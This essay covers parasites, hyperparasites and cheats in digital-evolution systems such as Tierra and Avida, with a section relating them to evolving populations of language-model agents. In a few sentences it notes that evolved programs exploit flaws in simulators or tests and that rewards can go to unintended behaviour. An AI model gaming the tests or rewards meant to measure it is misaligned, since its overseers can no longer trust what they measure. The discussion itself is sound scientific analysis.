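# Parasitism and cheating in digital evolution, and what they teach about populations of language-model agents

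## Digital organisms, Tierra and Avida

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, with occasional errors, and competes with other programs for processor time and memory. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, which studies living processes by building them in artificial media, have watched populations of these programs evolve. Much of this work has used Tierra, written by Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, and Avida, which followed in 1993 from a group at the California Institute of Technology. In Tierra, some programs soon evolved to reproduce by running their neighbours' code, and later ones cheated on neighbours that had come to depend on one another. In other systems, evolving programs have gained an advantage by exploiting flaws in the simulator or in the test meant to measure them. These outcomes, which nobody designed, now interest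 people outside biology because developers have begun to copy, modify and select AI agents built on language models. It is an open question how much of the older experience applies to these agents.

### The conditions for natural selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; these differences lead to different rates of survival and reproduction; and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations. A population needs copying, heritable variation and differential survival to evolve, and it will evolve as long as it has them.

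Lewontin's principles are deliberately general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so he counted cultural transmission alongside genes. They also don't require scarcity. A mixture of two bacterial strains will evolve even in a surplus of broth if one strain divides faster than the other. People who build digital worlds usually include scarcity anyway. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, lists the ingredients as reproduction, heritable variation and competition for limited resources. In a computer, resources are always limited because memory is finite.

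Philosophers have found counterexamples to Lewontin's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* describes a population in which parents with a certain trait have many offspring on average, and offspring resemble their parents on average, yet nothing changes because the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore replaces two of the principles with a single condition, Cov(*w*, *z′*) > 0, where *w* is the number of offspring a parent has and *z′* is the average value of the trait among those offspring. Parents with more offspring must tend to have offspring with higher values of the trait. Okasha also allows for a population in which selection favours a trait but the copying process pushes it the other way by the same amount, so an observer would see no evolution even though selection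 is occurring.

### Implicit and explicit fitness

Biologists measure fitness after the fact, by counting offspring. In an artificial world where organisms copy themselves, fitness is implicit, meaning that it is the reproductive success that results from competition in that world. The experimenter can instead write an explicit fitness function, which scores individuals to decide which ones reproduce. Karl Sims took this approach with his virtual creatures of 1994, which evolved bodies and movements in a simulated physical world. Taylor explains that Sims used a conventional genetic algorithm that rewarded particular behaviours, such as moving forward or following a target.

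In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) decided against having the simulator copy the organisms in his own work. He argued that the simulator's author would then also have to fix the criteria of selection in advance, and that such selection can "never be as creative as natural selection". Organisms that copy themselves may discover ways of exploiting one another, and each discovery creates a new standard of success that nobody specified.

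Taylor qualifies this claim. Self-copying leads to new kinds of exploitation only if the world also permits new kinds of interaction, and Tierra permitted only a few, all variations on finding, reading and running a neighbour's code. Taylor also reports an argument that some part of reproduction will always come from the programmer. This seems true of both Tierra and Avida, where programmers wrote the rules for allocating processor time and removing programs from memory, even though neither system uses a score to pick the parents.

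### Core War and Coreworld

One of Tierra's two forerunners was Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs compete in one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells with an instruction in each. The last program still running wins. The memory does not separate code from data, so any program can overwrite any other. Researchers still use the game as a test bed. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise Core War programs over many rounds, using simulated battles to give the programs an explicit score.

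Human players wrote the original Core War programs, and although some of these copied themselves, they did not evolve. Coreworld, which Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) describe in *Core-Evolution*, kept the game's language, Redcode, but added random errors to its copying instruction and limited how much computation each neighbourhood of memory could support. Every human-engineered program died out under these errors, but stable, cooperating clusters of instructions formed without a designer. Adami, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, judges the evolution experiments a failure because programs overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves and populations quickly died. The two accounts are compatible, because Coreworld produced lasting structures but not the lasting population of self-copying programs that Ray wanted.

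### How Tierra works

Tierra is a computer simulated in software, with its own machine language. Ray had three reasons for not evolving programs directly on real hardware. First, self-copying code that mutates could behave like a virus and be hard to eradicate, whereas Tierra's organisms are only data to the real computer. Second, code written for one machine would become obsolete with that machine. Third, almost any random change to a working program in an ordinary machine language breaks it.

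The memory is a single block of about 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each organism occupies a stretch of it and has its own virtual processor. The processor has four registers that each hold one number, an error flag, a ten-word stack and an instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction.

Two features of the language address the brittleness. The first is its small size. Tierra has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping a bit always gives another legal instruction. Redcode has only ten operations, but each carries operands, the values or addresses it acts on, and Ray counts about 10¹¹ instructions when these are included. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to construct any number it uses. To get 4, the first organism sets a register to zero, flips the lowest bit and shifts the result left twice.

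The other feature is addressing by template. In most machine languages, a jump contains the exact address of its target, so inserting or deleting a line can ruin it. In Tierra, the jump is instead followed by a short pattern of two instructions that do nothing, `nop_0` and `nop_1`. The system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern and moves the instruction pointer to the end of it. For instance, a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. If there is no match within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and counts as an error. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to their partners by matching surfaces. The search can extend beyond the organism that started it.

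Each organism in Tierra has the sole right to write to its own block of memory and to one other block that it may reserve for an offspring. However, any organism can read and run another's code, and Tierra's parasites depend on this asymmetry. Ray compared the arrangement to a semi-permeable membrane around a cell.

A circular queue called the slicer allocates processor time, letting each organism execute a small batch of instructions in turn. The experimenter can make batch size proportional to *L*ᵖ, where *L* is the length of the organism's genome (its sequence of instructions) and *p* is a setting. At *p* = 1, a program twice as long gets twice as many instructions per turn, so length gives no advantage or disadvantage. Higher values of *p* favour long programs, and lower values favour short ones. If every organism gets the same size batch, short programs win because they finish copying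 themselves in fewer turns.

A second queue, the reaper, controls death. Once the soup fills to a set level, such as 80 per cent, the reaper removes the organism at the top of the queue. Newborns enter at the bottom. An organism moves up one place when it causes an error, unless the one ahead of it has made more errors, and moves down when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. The chance of death therefore rises with age, and faulty programs reach the top sooner. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but does not erase its code.

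Mutation happens at two rates. The system flips one random bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed. During copying the rate is higher, with one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. An 80-instruction program therefore produces a copying error in roughly one of every 12 to 31 offspring. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so an operation that should add one may add two or nothing.

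### The ancestor

Ray started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. He wrote it to help debug the simulator and designed it only to copy itself. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* includes an annotated listing that shows the ancestor's layout, with the instructions numbered from 0.

| Instructions | Function |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Template 1111, marking the beginning |
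| 4–22 | Self-measurement: find the beginning and the end, compute the length |
| 23–26 | Template 1101, marking the reproduction loop |
| 27–38 | Reserve memory, call the copy procedure, divide, go back to 1101 |
| 39 | Filler between two templates |
| 40–43 | Template 1100, marking the copy procedure |
| 44–74 | Copy procedure, with its own inner templates |
| 75–78 | Template 1110, marking the end |
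| 79 | Filler separating the organism from the next one |

The program first measures itself. It searches backwards for the complement of 0000, which is the 1111 at its start, and forwards for the complement of 0001, which is the 1110 at its end. It subtracts one address from the other and, with small corrections, gets its size, 80. It then reserves a block of that size for the daughter and calls the copy procedure by searching for 1100.

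The copy procedure is a loop that executes ten instructions per pass. Each pass copies one instruction from mother to daughter, lowers a counter that started at 80, checks whether the counter has reached zero, and moves both addresses forward by one. When the counter reaches zero, control returns to the main loop and the program executes `divide`. The mother then loses write access to the new block, and the daughter receives an instruction pointer and a place in both queues. The mother starts the next daughter without measuring itself again, so the first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later copy takes 813.

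Of the 80 instructions, 48 only form templates, which consist of six marks and six references to them. Some of the marks differ by a single bit. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 makes the mark of the copy procedure identical to the mark of the end, which can give rise to a parasite.

Starting from one ancestor, the soup fills to the 80 per cent level in about 400,000 executed instructions, when it holds about 375 adults and their unfinished daughters. From then on, every birth requires a death elsewhere. Software that Ray called the genebank records each new genotype, or distinct sequence of instructions. Each genotype's name combines its length with a three-letter label assigned in order of appearance, so the ancestor is 0080aaa, the next genotype of the same length is 0080aab, and the first one with 45 instructions is 0045aaa. The genebank also stores each genotype's immediate parent,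 so researchers can reconstruct a whole lineage, the chain of ancestors and descendants linked by copying. Several days of running produced more than 29,000 self-replicating genotypes of over 300 different lengths.

### Avida

Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami modelled Avida on Tierra but gave each program its own private memory. Avida's world is a grid whose edges join up, and each cell holds at most one program. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2016) describes how a program reproduces in four steps. The program reserves space for a daughter genome, moves its read and write pointers one genome's length apart, loops over a copy instruction, and divides. In the usual spatial set-up, the daughter goes into the parent's own cell or one of the eight around it. If all nine are full, the daughter replaces the occupant of one chosen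 at random, regardless of that occupant's age or record of errors.

The larger difference from Tierra is how Avida allocates processor time. Programs in Avida can read binary numbers from the environment and write numbers back, and the system checks whether the output is a logic function of the input. Each organism has a "merit" that determines its share of processor time, and performing logic functions multiplies it. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) lists the multipliers in the standard environment: 2 for NOT and NAND, 4 for OR-NOT and AND, 8 for AND-NOT and OR, 16 for NOR and XOR, and 32 for EQUALS. The multipliers compound, so a program that performed all nine functions would have 2²⁵ (about 33 million) times its starting merit. NAND is the only logical operation in the instruction set, so the other functions have to evolve from it. According to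 Adami, a skilled programmer needs at least 19 lines to write XOR this way.

Avida experiments, too, usually start from a hand-written ancestor, and results from C G and colleagues suggest why. They tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could copy themselves. No shorter program can copy itself. Avida has an analysis mode for tests of this kind, which runs one genotype alone through its life cycle. Researchers also run a genotype alone to learn whether it depends on others. An organism that reproduces among others but not alone needs a host.

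*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) classes selection in Avida as implicit, because programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring. Taylor points out that the pressure towards complexity came from the experimenters, who supplied nine rewards of increasing difficulty. Both descriptions are accurate, because Avida does not select parents by score, but the experimenter decides which abilities earn the processor time needed for reproduction. Like an explicit score, such a reward can go to behaviour the experimenter did not intend.

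Avida's private memories limit its use for studying exploitation. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* notes that organisms in Tierra can affect each other through template matches or by running off the end of their own code. Neither is possible in the basic version of Avida, where programs compete for cells and time, and Adami wrote that the system had virtually no coevolution. Researchers who later wanted parasites in Avida had to build in a means of infection.

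### Populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, a memory and tools, to act on tasks. A population of such agents can meet Lewontin's three conditions even if every agent uses the same underlying model, because agents can inherit instructions, notes in memory, tools and the code that runs the loop, all of which lie outside the model. A developer or another agent can copy any of these into a new agent. Variation can come from random edits, but more often a language model does the rewriting. Kumar and colleagues use one to mutate their Core War programs, giving it an existing program and asking for changes that might improve it, and they cite earlier work that evolved prompts and agents' code with language models. Differential survival follows if someone keeps the agents with the best scores (explicit fitness) or if some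 agents obtain more computing time or more copies than others (implicit fitness). Okasha's condition needs more care, because a language model's revisions are not random in the way a flipped bit is. If the model tends to rewrite instructions in a particular direction, the population will drift that way even without selection.

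## Parasites and hyperparasites in Tierra

A parasite is a self-copying program that reproduces by using the code or resources of another program, its host, and gives nothing in return. Parasites appeared in Tierra's first run, which Ray started on the night of 3 January 1990, according to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992). A type with 79 instructions overtook the 80-instruction ancestor, and slightly shorter types followed. Then a program appeared with only 45 instructions, which Ray thought far too short to copy itself. Its numbers rose as those of the most common full-length type fell, then dropped as the full-length programs recovered.

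### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Changing a single bit is enough to produce the 45-instruction program. In Ray's (1995) listing, *Assembler source code for the ancestral creature*, the markers for the copy procedure (1100) and the end of the program (1110) differ only in their third digit. Flipping the lowest bit of instruction 42 therefore turns the copy-procedure marker into a second end marker.

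A newborn with this mutation measures itself in the usual way, finding its beginning at address 0 and then searching forwards for 1110. The search stops at the false marker, 35 instructions too early, and returns the address just after it, 44 instead of 79. The program adds one for the filler instruction that normally follows the end marker, subtracts its starting address and gets a length of 45 instead of 80. It therefore reserves only enough memory for a 45-instruction daughter.

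To fill that space, the mutant mother has to call the copy procedure by searching for 1100, a pattern it no longer contains. The working part of its own procedure is still there, but the call cannot find it. So the mother, although as long as the ancestor, already needs a neighbour's copy procedure. Ray describes this dependence only in the daughter.

The daughter, named 0045aaa in the genebank, receives instructions 0 to 44. It has the self-measurement code and the reproduction loop, but only the first instruction of the copy procedure, which now serves as filler at its end. The altered marker that was an error in the mother is in the right place in the daughter, so 0045aaa measures itself correctly and its daughters are also 45 instructions long.

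When the parasite 0045aaa calls for a copy procedure, the search for one continues past its own code into neighbouring organisms. If an ancestor's copy procedure lies within the search limit, the parasite's instruction pointer moves there, and the parasite's processor executes the host's instructions. The processor's registers still hold the parasite's location and length and the address of its daughter, so the host's code copies the parasite. The procedure ends with a return instruction that reads the return address from the parasite's stack, so control goes back to the parasite, which divides and starts on the next daughter. The host loses no processor time, and its code does not change.

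Ray (1996), in *parasites*, says that parasites reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts, which is consistent with the ancestor's figures. A parasite copies 35 fewer instructions than the ancestor, and copying each one takes ten executed instructions. It therefore executes 463 instructions instead of the ancestor's 813, which makes it about 1.75 times as fast.

The advantage disappears if the slicer allocates processor time in proportion to program length, because the parasite then needs about 10.3 turns per daughter and the ancestor about 10.2. Ray calls the parasite, 0045aaa, the better competitor in an environment that favours small programs, and he studied host–parasite ecology in detail only in such environments.

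The mutation is also common enough to explain why parasites appeared so soon. Flipping one particular bit in the ancestor's 80-instruction, 400-bit genome produces this parasite. At Ray's copying error rates, that bit flips about once in every 5,000 to 12,500 births. A soup full of ancestors produces roughly 1,200 births per million executed instructions, so copying errors alone should produce the mutant every 4 to 10 million instructions. Ray reports that parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions, slightly earlier than this estimate, probably because other mutations can also produce parasites.

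### The isolation test

A short program is not necessarily a parasite. According to Levy, Ray guessed that a program needed at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself. But Ray (1994) reports in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that evolution later produced fully self-replicating programs with as few as 22 instructions, half the length of the first parasite.

One version of Tierra's genebank saved any genotype that reproduced twice in the soup and produced at least one identical offspring. A parasite surrounded by hosts can meet that standard, so inclusion in the genebank does not show that a genotype can replicate on its own. The published table of "self-replicating" genotypes includes 191 that are 45 instructions long.

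The direct check for parasitism is the isolation test, in which the experimenter runs one genotype alone. 0045aaa cannot reproduce alone because its call for a copy procedure finds no match. A program that fails this test may simply be broken, so the experimenter repeats the run with a suspected host present. 0045aaa reproduces when the ancestor is nearby.

A program that cannot reproduce alone depends on another, but the dependence can be mutual. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two programs, one of 46 instructions and one of 64. Both contained the code for self-measurement, but only the longer one had the copy procedure. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership in which both reproduced, each using code that the other supplied. Both would fail an isolation test, just as the parasite 0045aaa does, so identifying a parasite requires examining what each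 program gets from the other. Ray did not know whether such partnerships ever evolved without his help.

### Resistant hosts and the parasite that got round them

Evolving populations eventually became resistant to the parasite 0045aaa. In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated for long periods, during which new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested this resistance by placing selected genotypes together in a new soup.

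| Parasite | Host | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0045aaa | 0080aaa (the ancestor) | Both persist in a stable cycle |
| 0045aaa | 0079aab, one on each side of the parasite | The parasite reproduces a little, then quickly dies out |
| 0051aaa to 0051aan (14 genotypes) | 0079aab | None can invade |
| 0051aao | 0079aab | Both persist in a stable cycle |

The successful invader, 0051aao, was an immediate descendant of 0045aaa in which seven instructions had replaced instruction 39. The 14 genotypes that failed were just as long, so the content of the new code must have mattered, not the extra length. Ray (1995), in *circumvention of immunity to parasites*, says only that the seven instructions were "of unknown origin". The insertion must have come from something other than a bit flip, which changes an instruction without adding any.

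Ray's 1991 paper does not explain how 0079aab resisted parasites or how 0051aao overcame the resistance. Later accounts partly explain this. According to Levy, a parasite kept a record of its size and location in its processor's registers, and an immune host's code made the parasite lose that record. The host then had to measure itself again before each reproduction. In 1994 Ray wrote that parasites could get around an immune mechanism by measuring themselves again too.

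The ancestor's code makes this explanation plausible. Its copy procedure saves three registers at the start and restores them at the end. A parasite runs the procedure on its own processor, so if a host's version failed to restore the registers properly, the parasite would finish its first copy with the wrong size or location in its registers. Like the ancestor, 0045aaa measures itself only once, so its later copies would fail. This would fit the table, where the parasite reproduces a little before it dies out.

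Levy writes that the defence made hosts longer, but 0079aab is one instruction shorter than the ancestor, so he may be describing a different immune host. The insertion at instruction 39 in 0051aao comes straight after the jump that returns the program to its reproduction loop without a new measurement, and it could have changed where that jump led. Confirming this would take a trace of 0051aao as it runs, which Ray's paper does not include.

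It is also unclear how often parasites overcame resistance. In 1991 Ray wrote that they "occasionally" invaded populations of 79-instruction hosts. Ray (1996), in *immunity*, makes the stronger claim that parasites generally return after a time and that the advantage alternates between hosts and parasites. He illustrates this with four pictures of a soup, but the last shows the immune hosts dominant and the parasites close to extinction. None of these accounts gives the number of runs in which parasites came back.

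### A host that captures the parasite's processor

In Tierra, a hyperparasite is an organism that exploits parasites to reproduce. In biology the word usually means a parasite that lives on another parasite, but Tierra's hyperparasites descended from hosts. Ray analyzed one, 0080gai, which is 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, and differs from it in 19 of them. Two changes in its behavior explain its effect on parasites.

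One difference between the ancestor and the hyperparasite 0080gai is at the end of the copy procedure. The ancestor's procedure ends with a return instruction that sends a visiting parasite's processor back to the parasite. In 0080gai, the procedure ends with a jump to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop, so the parasite's instruction pointer stays inside the hyperparasite's code.

The other change is that 0080gai measures itself again after every reproduction. When the hyperparasite's own processor runs this code, the measurement is merely redundant. When a captured processor runs it, the registers that held the parasite's location and length receive those of the hyperparasite instead. Put together, the steps are as follows:

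1. The parasite reserves 45 instructions of memory and calls the hyperparasite's copy procedure.
2. The procedure copies the parasite into the reserved space.
3. Control passes to the hyperparasite's reproduction loop, which executes `divide`. The parasite's first daughter is born.
4. The parasite's processor carries on into the self-measurement code, which loads the hyperparasite's location and its length of 80.
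5. The processor reserves 80 instructions of memory and copies the hyperparasite into them. It then repeats the cycle from step 4.

In 1994 Ray confirmed that a parasite replicates only once before the hyperparasite captures its processor. With only one daughter, a parasite can at best replace itself, so parasite numbers cannot grow where every available host is a hyperparasite. The hyperparasite gains a second processor. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, shows one producing two daughters at the same time, one with its own processor and one with the captured processor.

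In Ray's description, the hyperparasite 0080gai executes the same instructions whether or not a parasite is nearby, and the capture happens because the parasite's processor enters that code. Levy instead writes that hyperparasites constantly check for parasites and attack when they detect one, but Ray describes no such detection in 0080gai.

0080gai can also reproduce alone, so it passes the isolation test. The test detects organisms that need a host to reproduce, but not those that exploit others only when they have the opportunity. To identify a hyperparasite, an experimenter has to grow the organism with parasites and record whose genome each processor copies.

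### How strong the evidence is

Some of these episodes happened in sequence, though they are often told as a single history in which parasites appear, hosts resist, parasites adapt and hyperparasites eliminate them. *TIERRA UPDATE*, Ray's 1991 notice releasing the source code, places the published arms race within a period of a billion executed instructions. Ray told Levy that hyperparasites had driven parasites extinct at around 550 million instructions and that he had not expected to see parasites again. The parasites returned after the hyperparasites began to depend on one another.

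The evidence is strongest for what individual genotypes do. A genotype is a short list of instructions, so a researcher can read it, run it alone and run it beside another genotype. Tracing the code of one good specimen is enough to establish that 0080gai captures a parasite's processor.

Levy reports that the main effects kept recurring, with parasites emerging within a few million instructions and an arms race following. Ray is more cautious about the later stages, saying that immunity evolves "in some runs" and that hosts "sometimes" become hyperparasites. He gives no count of runs with and without each outcome, and he does not say which of the 19 changed instructions in 0080gai were needed for the capture or in what order they arose. Parasites therefore seem to evolve regularly under Tierra's usual settings. Hyperparasites can also evolve, but how often is unknown.

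### Host and parasite numbers without evolution

Ray also wanted to know how hosts and parasites affected each other's numbers when neither was evolving. Genomes kept changing even at a mutation rate of zero, because parasites copied code sloppily and moved pieces of it between organisms. For the ecological experiments, he therefore turned off mutation and also required organisms to breed true.

Ray had not worked out how the scrambling happened. He suspected that parasites could not distinguish living code from dead or unfinished code. Because dead code stays in the soup, a parasite's call may lead to an old copy procedure that a newer organism has partly replaced. In one experiment that Levy describes, Ray turned off both background mutation and copying errors, put hosts and parasites into the soup and let them evolve, and diversity still emerged. Parasites were thus a source of variation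 as well as selection in Tierra, and they may have supplied the seven unexplained instructions in 0051aao.

With genomes held constant, the parasite 0045aaa and its hosts went through repeated cycles. While hosts were common, most parasites had a copy procedure within reach, and they spread because they reproduced faster than hosts. As parasites filled the soup, hosts became scarce, and many parasites had no host within their search limit. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered.

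Ray identifies these as Lotka–Volterra cycles, after a standard model of predators and prey. With *H* for hosts and *P* for parasites, the model is:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *bHP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cHP* − *mP*

Hosts multiply at rate *a* and parasites die at rate *m*. The terms containing *HP* describe encounters, which reduce the number of hosts in proportion to *b* and increase the number of parasites in proportion to *c*. The model reproduces the main feature of Tierra's cycles, which is that parasites undermine their own growth by making hosts rare.

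The predator-prey model fits the hosts less well than the parasites. A predator removes the prey it meets, whereas 0045aaa does nothing to the host whose code it runs. Hosts decline because the reaper removes other organisms to free memory for the parasites' daughters. The model also lets hosts multiply without limit when parasites are absent, but the soup holds only 60,000 instructions. Ray's paper does not estimate the model's coefficients, so the comparison concerns only the general pattern.

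### Does a parasite preserve diversity?

Ray next tested whether parasites affected how many kinds of host could live together. He began with pairs of self-sufficient hosts of different lengths, in an environment that favoured short programs. The populations of a 79-instruction genotype and an 80-instruction one settled into a small, repeating cycle, as did those of 79 and 81. When the 79-instruction genotype was paired with an 82-instruction one, the cycle was stable for about 4 million executed instructions and then became chaotic, with neither genotype ahead. The 79-instruction genotype had a clear advantage over a 90-instruction one, and a 93-instruction competitor died out after about 6 million executed instructions.

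A program's survival depended on how many instructions it executed to reproduce as well as on its length. An 89-instruction type disappeared in under a million instructions because it executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to reproduce.

The main trial began with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. Ray then repeated the trial with the same community plus the parasite 0045aaa. This time 15 host lengths survived, along with the parasite's. He suggested that this was what ecologists call a "keystone" effect, in which one species keeps a strong competitor from excluding the rest. He later told Levy that a predator doubles diversity by holding back the dominant host.

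The difference is large, but Ray describes only one community with the parasite and one without. Part of the effect could also come from how he measured time. Tierra's clock counts every instruction, including those that parasites execute, so hosts in the soup with parasites executed fewer of the 30 million instructions and went through fewer generations. Some of the 15 surviving types may have been dying out, only more slowly. A longer run, or a count of host generations, would help to distinguish delayed extinction from lasting coexistence.

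The keystone explanation also has a gap, because Ray does not show why the parasite should burden the shortest hosts most. A predator can hold back the strongest competitor by eating more of it, but 0045aaa takes nothing from the host it uses, and its daughters occupy memory that a host of any length might have filled.

A later University of Oklahoma dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, describes a predator designed for Tierra that had to take processor time from its prey to survive and reproduce. The predator and prey went through cycles much like those Ray reported. With mutation off, however, predators that took prey types in proportion to their abundance did not keep competing types together. Coexistence was stable only when predators took a disproportionate share of the more common type, which gave the rarer one a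 chance to recover.

These predators took processor time and 0045aaa does not, so the dissertation does not directly test Ray's result. It does show that the presence of an exploiter is not enough to preserve diversity in Tierra, because the outcome depends on which organisms the exploiter harms. With mutation turned back on, communities under persistent, intensive predation were more diverse than communities without predators.

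### Is a parasite that does no direct harm still a parasite?

Ray had doubts about how to classify 0045aaa. In his 1991 paper, he called organisms of its type "commensal parasites", and in 1994 he described informational parasitism as a commensal relationship. In ecology, a commensal benefits from another organism without helping or harming it. The University of Delaware's Messenger quotes him as listing "parasites that cause their hosts no harm" among Tierra's surprises.

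The argument for his view is that the host keeps its copy procedure and all its processor time while a parasite runs the host's code, so it can go on reproducing. Host numbers do fall when parasites spread, but any competitor that reproduced faster would have the same effect. For example, a self-sufficient program of 22 instructions could displace the ancestor without running the ancestor's code.

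But the parasite is a faster competitor only because it uses its hosts. The ancestor executes about 350 instructions per daughter to copy the 35 that the parasite lacks, while 0045aaa uses a host's copy procedure without doing that copying. The indirect harm to hosts is slight while the soup has free memory and greater once each birth requires a death. The parasite's speed advantage disappears if processor time is proportional to length. If harm were part of the definition, the same program would be a parasite under some settings and not under others.

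For that reason it is better to define a parasite by what it uses and whether it gives anything back, and to treat harm as a separate question. By this definition 0045aaa is a parasite, but the two halves of the dissected ancestor are not, because each supplies code that the other needs.

Ray observed that parasites use other organisms for information, whereas hyperparasites use them for energy, which in Tierra means processor time. Any number of organisms can run the same copy procedure, but a processor cannot copy the parasite while it is copying the hyperparasite 0080gai. The parasite loses that time however much memory is free. The hyperparasite therefore does more direct damage to the parasite, despite what the names suggest, than the parasite does to its host.

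Informational parasitism also makes energy parasitism possible. Ray pointed out in 1996 that a parasite becomes vulnerable by executing another organism's code. 0080gai cannot alter a parasite's memory or registers from outside, so it gains control only when the parasite's processor executes instructions that overwrite those registers.

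## Cheats that exploit cooperation

A cheat benefits from a cooperative arrangement without contributing to it. It therefore needs others that help one another, whereas a parasite needs only a host. In Tierra, the parasite 0045aaa could live off the ancestor, which did nothing for its neighbours, but cheats could not arise until some organisms relied on each other's help. A cheat that cannot reproduce without the contributors is also their parasite.

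### A cheat in Tierra

Ray traces Tierra's first social organisms to the success of the hyperparasites. After the hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, the organisms left in the soup were close relatives, and organisms of 61 instructions soon dominated it. One of them, 0061acg, can reproduce only in a group.

0061acg measures itself again after each reproduction, as other hyperparasites do, but it returns to its measuring code by jumping to a template at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar organism sits just before it in memory, the jump finds that template at the end of the neighbour's genome. The instruction pointer then runs off the neighbour's end, having executed nothing of consequence, and enters 0061acg at its first instruction. Without such a neighbour the program fails, so each organism in a row depends on the one before it.

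Ray thinks the advantage of this arrangement was smaller size. 0061acg is 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because its templates have three instructions instead of four. Shortening all twelve of the ancestor's templates would account for 12 of the 19 instructions saved. However, the ancestor's templates are all different, and three binary digits allow only eight patterns, so some patterns have to serve two purposes. Catching one another's jumps helps the organisms function despite this ambiguity.

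A single 0061acg fails the isolation test, but identical copies placed side by side can reproduce, which copies of the parasite 0045aaa cannot.

The cheat 0027aab, which is 27 instructions long, sits between two of these social organisms, so a pointer that runs off the end of the first enters the cheat instead of the second. The cheat loads its own location and length into the processor's registers, then sends the pointer to the second organism at a point past the measuring code. The second organism's reproduction loop then runs with the wrong measurements and copies the cheat.

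In a group of 0061acg, every member lets a visiting pointer pass through unchanged, but 0027aab does not. Letting a pointer through is almost no burden, because the visitor's own processor executes the instructions. 0027aab gains by taking a neighbour's processor time rather than by saving effort, which may be why Ray also calls it a "hyper-hyper-parasite". It is still a cheat, because it can capture that processor only through the cooperative arrangement. An organism that returned directly to its own beginning would never send its pointer through the gap.

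Ray explains how the cheat works but gives no population figures, so it is unclear whether 0027aab destroyed the groups it invaded or settled into some balance with them.

### Why cheating pays

In most discussions of cheating, contributors give something up, and cheats gain by keeping it. Suppose individuals meet in pairs, and each can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3.

| | Partner contributes | Partner cheats |
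|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a contributor | 2 | −1 |
| Payoff to a cheat | 3 | 0 |

A cheat gets 1 more than a contributor would, whatever the partner does. If pairs form at random and a fraction *x* of the population contributes, contributors average 3*x* − 1 and cheats average 3*x*. If payoff determines reproduction, the cheats keep increasing, even though this lowers the population's average payoff, 2*x*, from 2 when everyone contributes towards 0 when everyone cheats.

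The result changes if individuals tend to meet their own type. If each individual meets its own type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise, contributors average 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*x* − 1, while cheats average 3(1 − *r*)*x*. Contributors do better when 3*r* > 1, or *r* is above one third. For a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, the condition is *rb* > *c*, a version of Hamilton's rule from biology.

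This arithmetic complicates Ray's argument that high relatedness among the hyperparasites provided the conditions for sociality in Tierra. Uniformity would have helped 0061acg get started, since a compatible neighbour was likely to be nearby, but it gives no protection against cheats. Contributors are protected only if they meet other contributors more often than cheats do, and a cheat that has just arrived in a uniform population is surrounded by contributors.

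### Molecules that are copied but do not copy others

Simulations of early molecular evolution contain a cheat of the more usual kind. In these models, some molecules can copy others, and every molecule needs another to copy it. A molecule that is copied but never copies others saves the time that copying takes. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* (Takeuchi and Hogeweg, 2008) calls such molecules parasites. They are parasites because they cannot multiply alone, and also cheats because they withhold a service that the other molecules provide to one another.

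Each molecule in the model is a string of 50 bases (A, C, G or U, as in RNA). The molecules live on a 512 by 512 grid that wraps around at the edges, and each square holds at most one molecule. Standard RNA-folding software computes each molecule's folded shape, including any loose ends. Two adjacent molecules can bind if a loose end of one pairs with the opposite loose end of the other. The probability of binding is 1 − e^*G*, where each G–C pair adds −0.15 to *G*, each A–U pair −0.1 and each G–U pair −0.05. Five G–C pairs give a probability of about 53 per cent, and five A–U pairs about 39 per cent.

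A bound molecule can copy its partner if it folds into a particular shape, as about 4 per cent of random strings do, and if there is an empty square next to the pair. The copy is complementary to the original, so a lineage's sequence and its complement both have to work. Molecules also move randomly into empty squares and have a 3 per cent chance of decaying at each step. Takeuchi and Hogeweg started each run with identical copies of one molecule that could copy others, so cheats could arise only through copying errors.

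The outcome depended on the error rate.

| Errors per base | Errors per 50-base copy, on average | Types that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.75 | One copier, which binds with a string of Cs |
| 0.013 | 0.65 | The same copier and a cheat rich in Gs, which the copier binds |
| 0.008 | 0.4 | Both of these and a second copier, which binds with As |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | All three and a second cheat, rich in Us, which the second copier binds |

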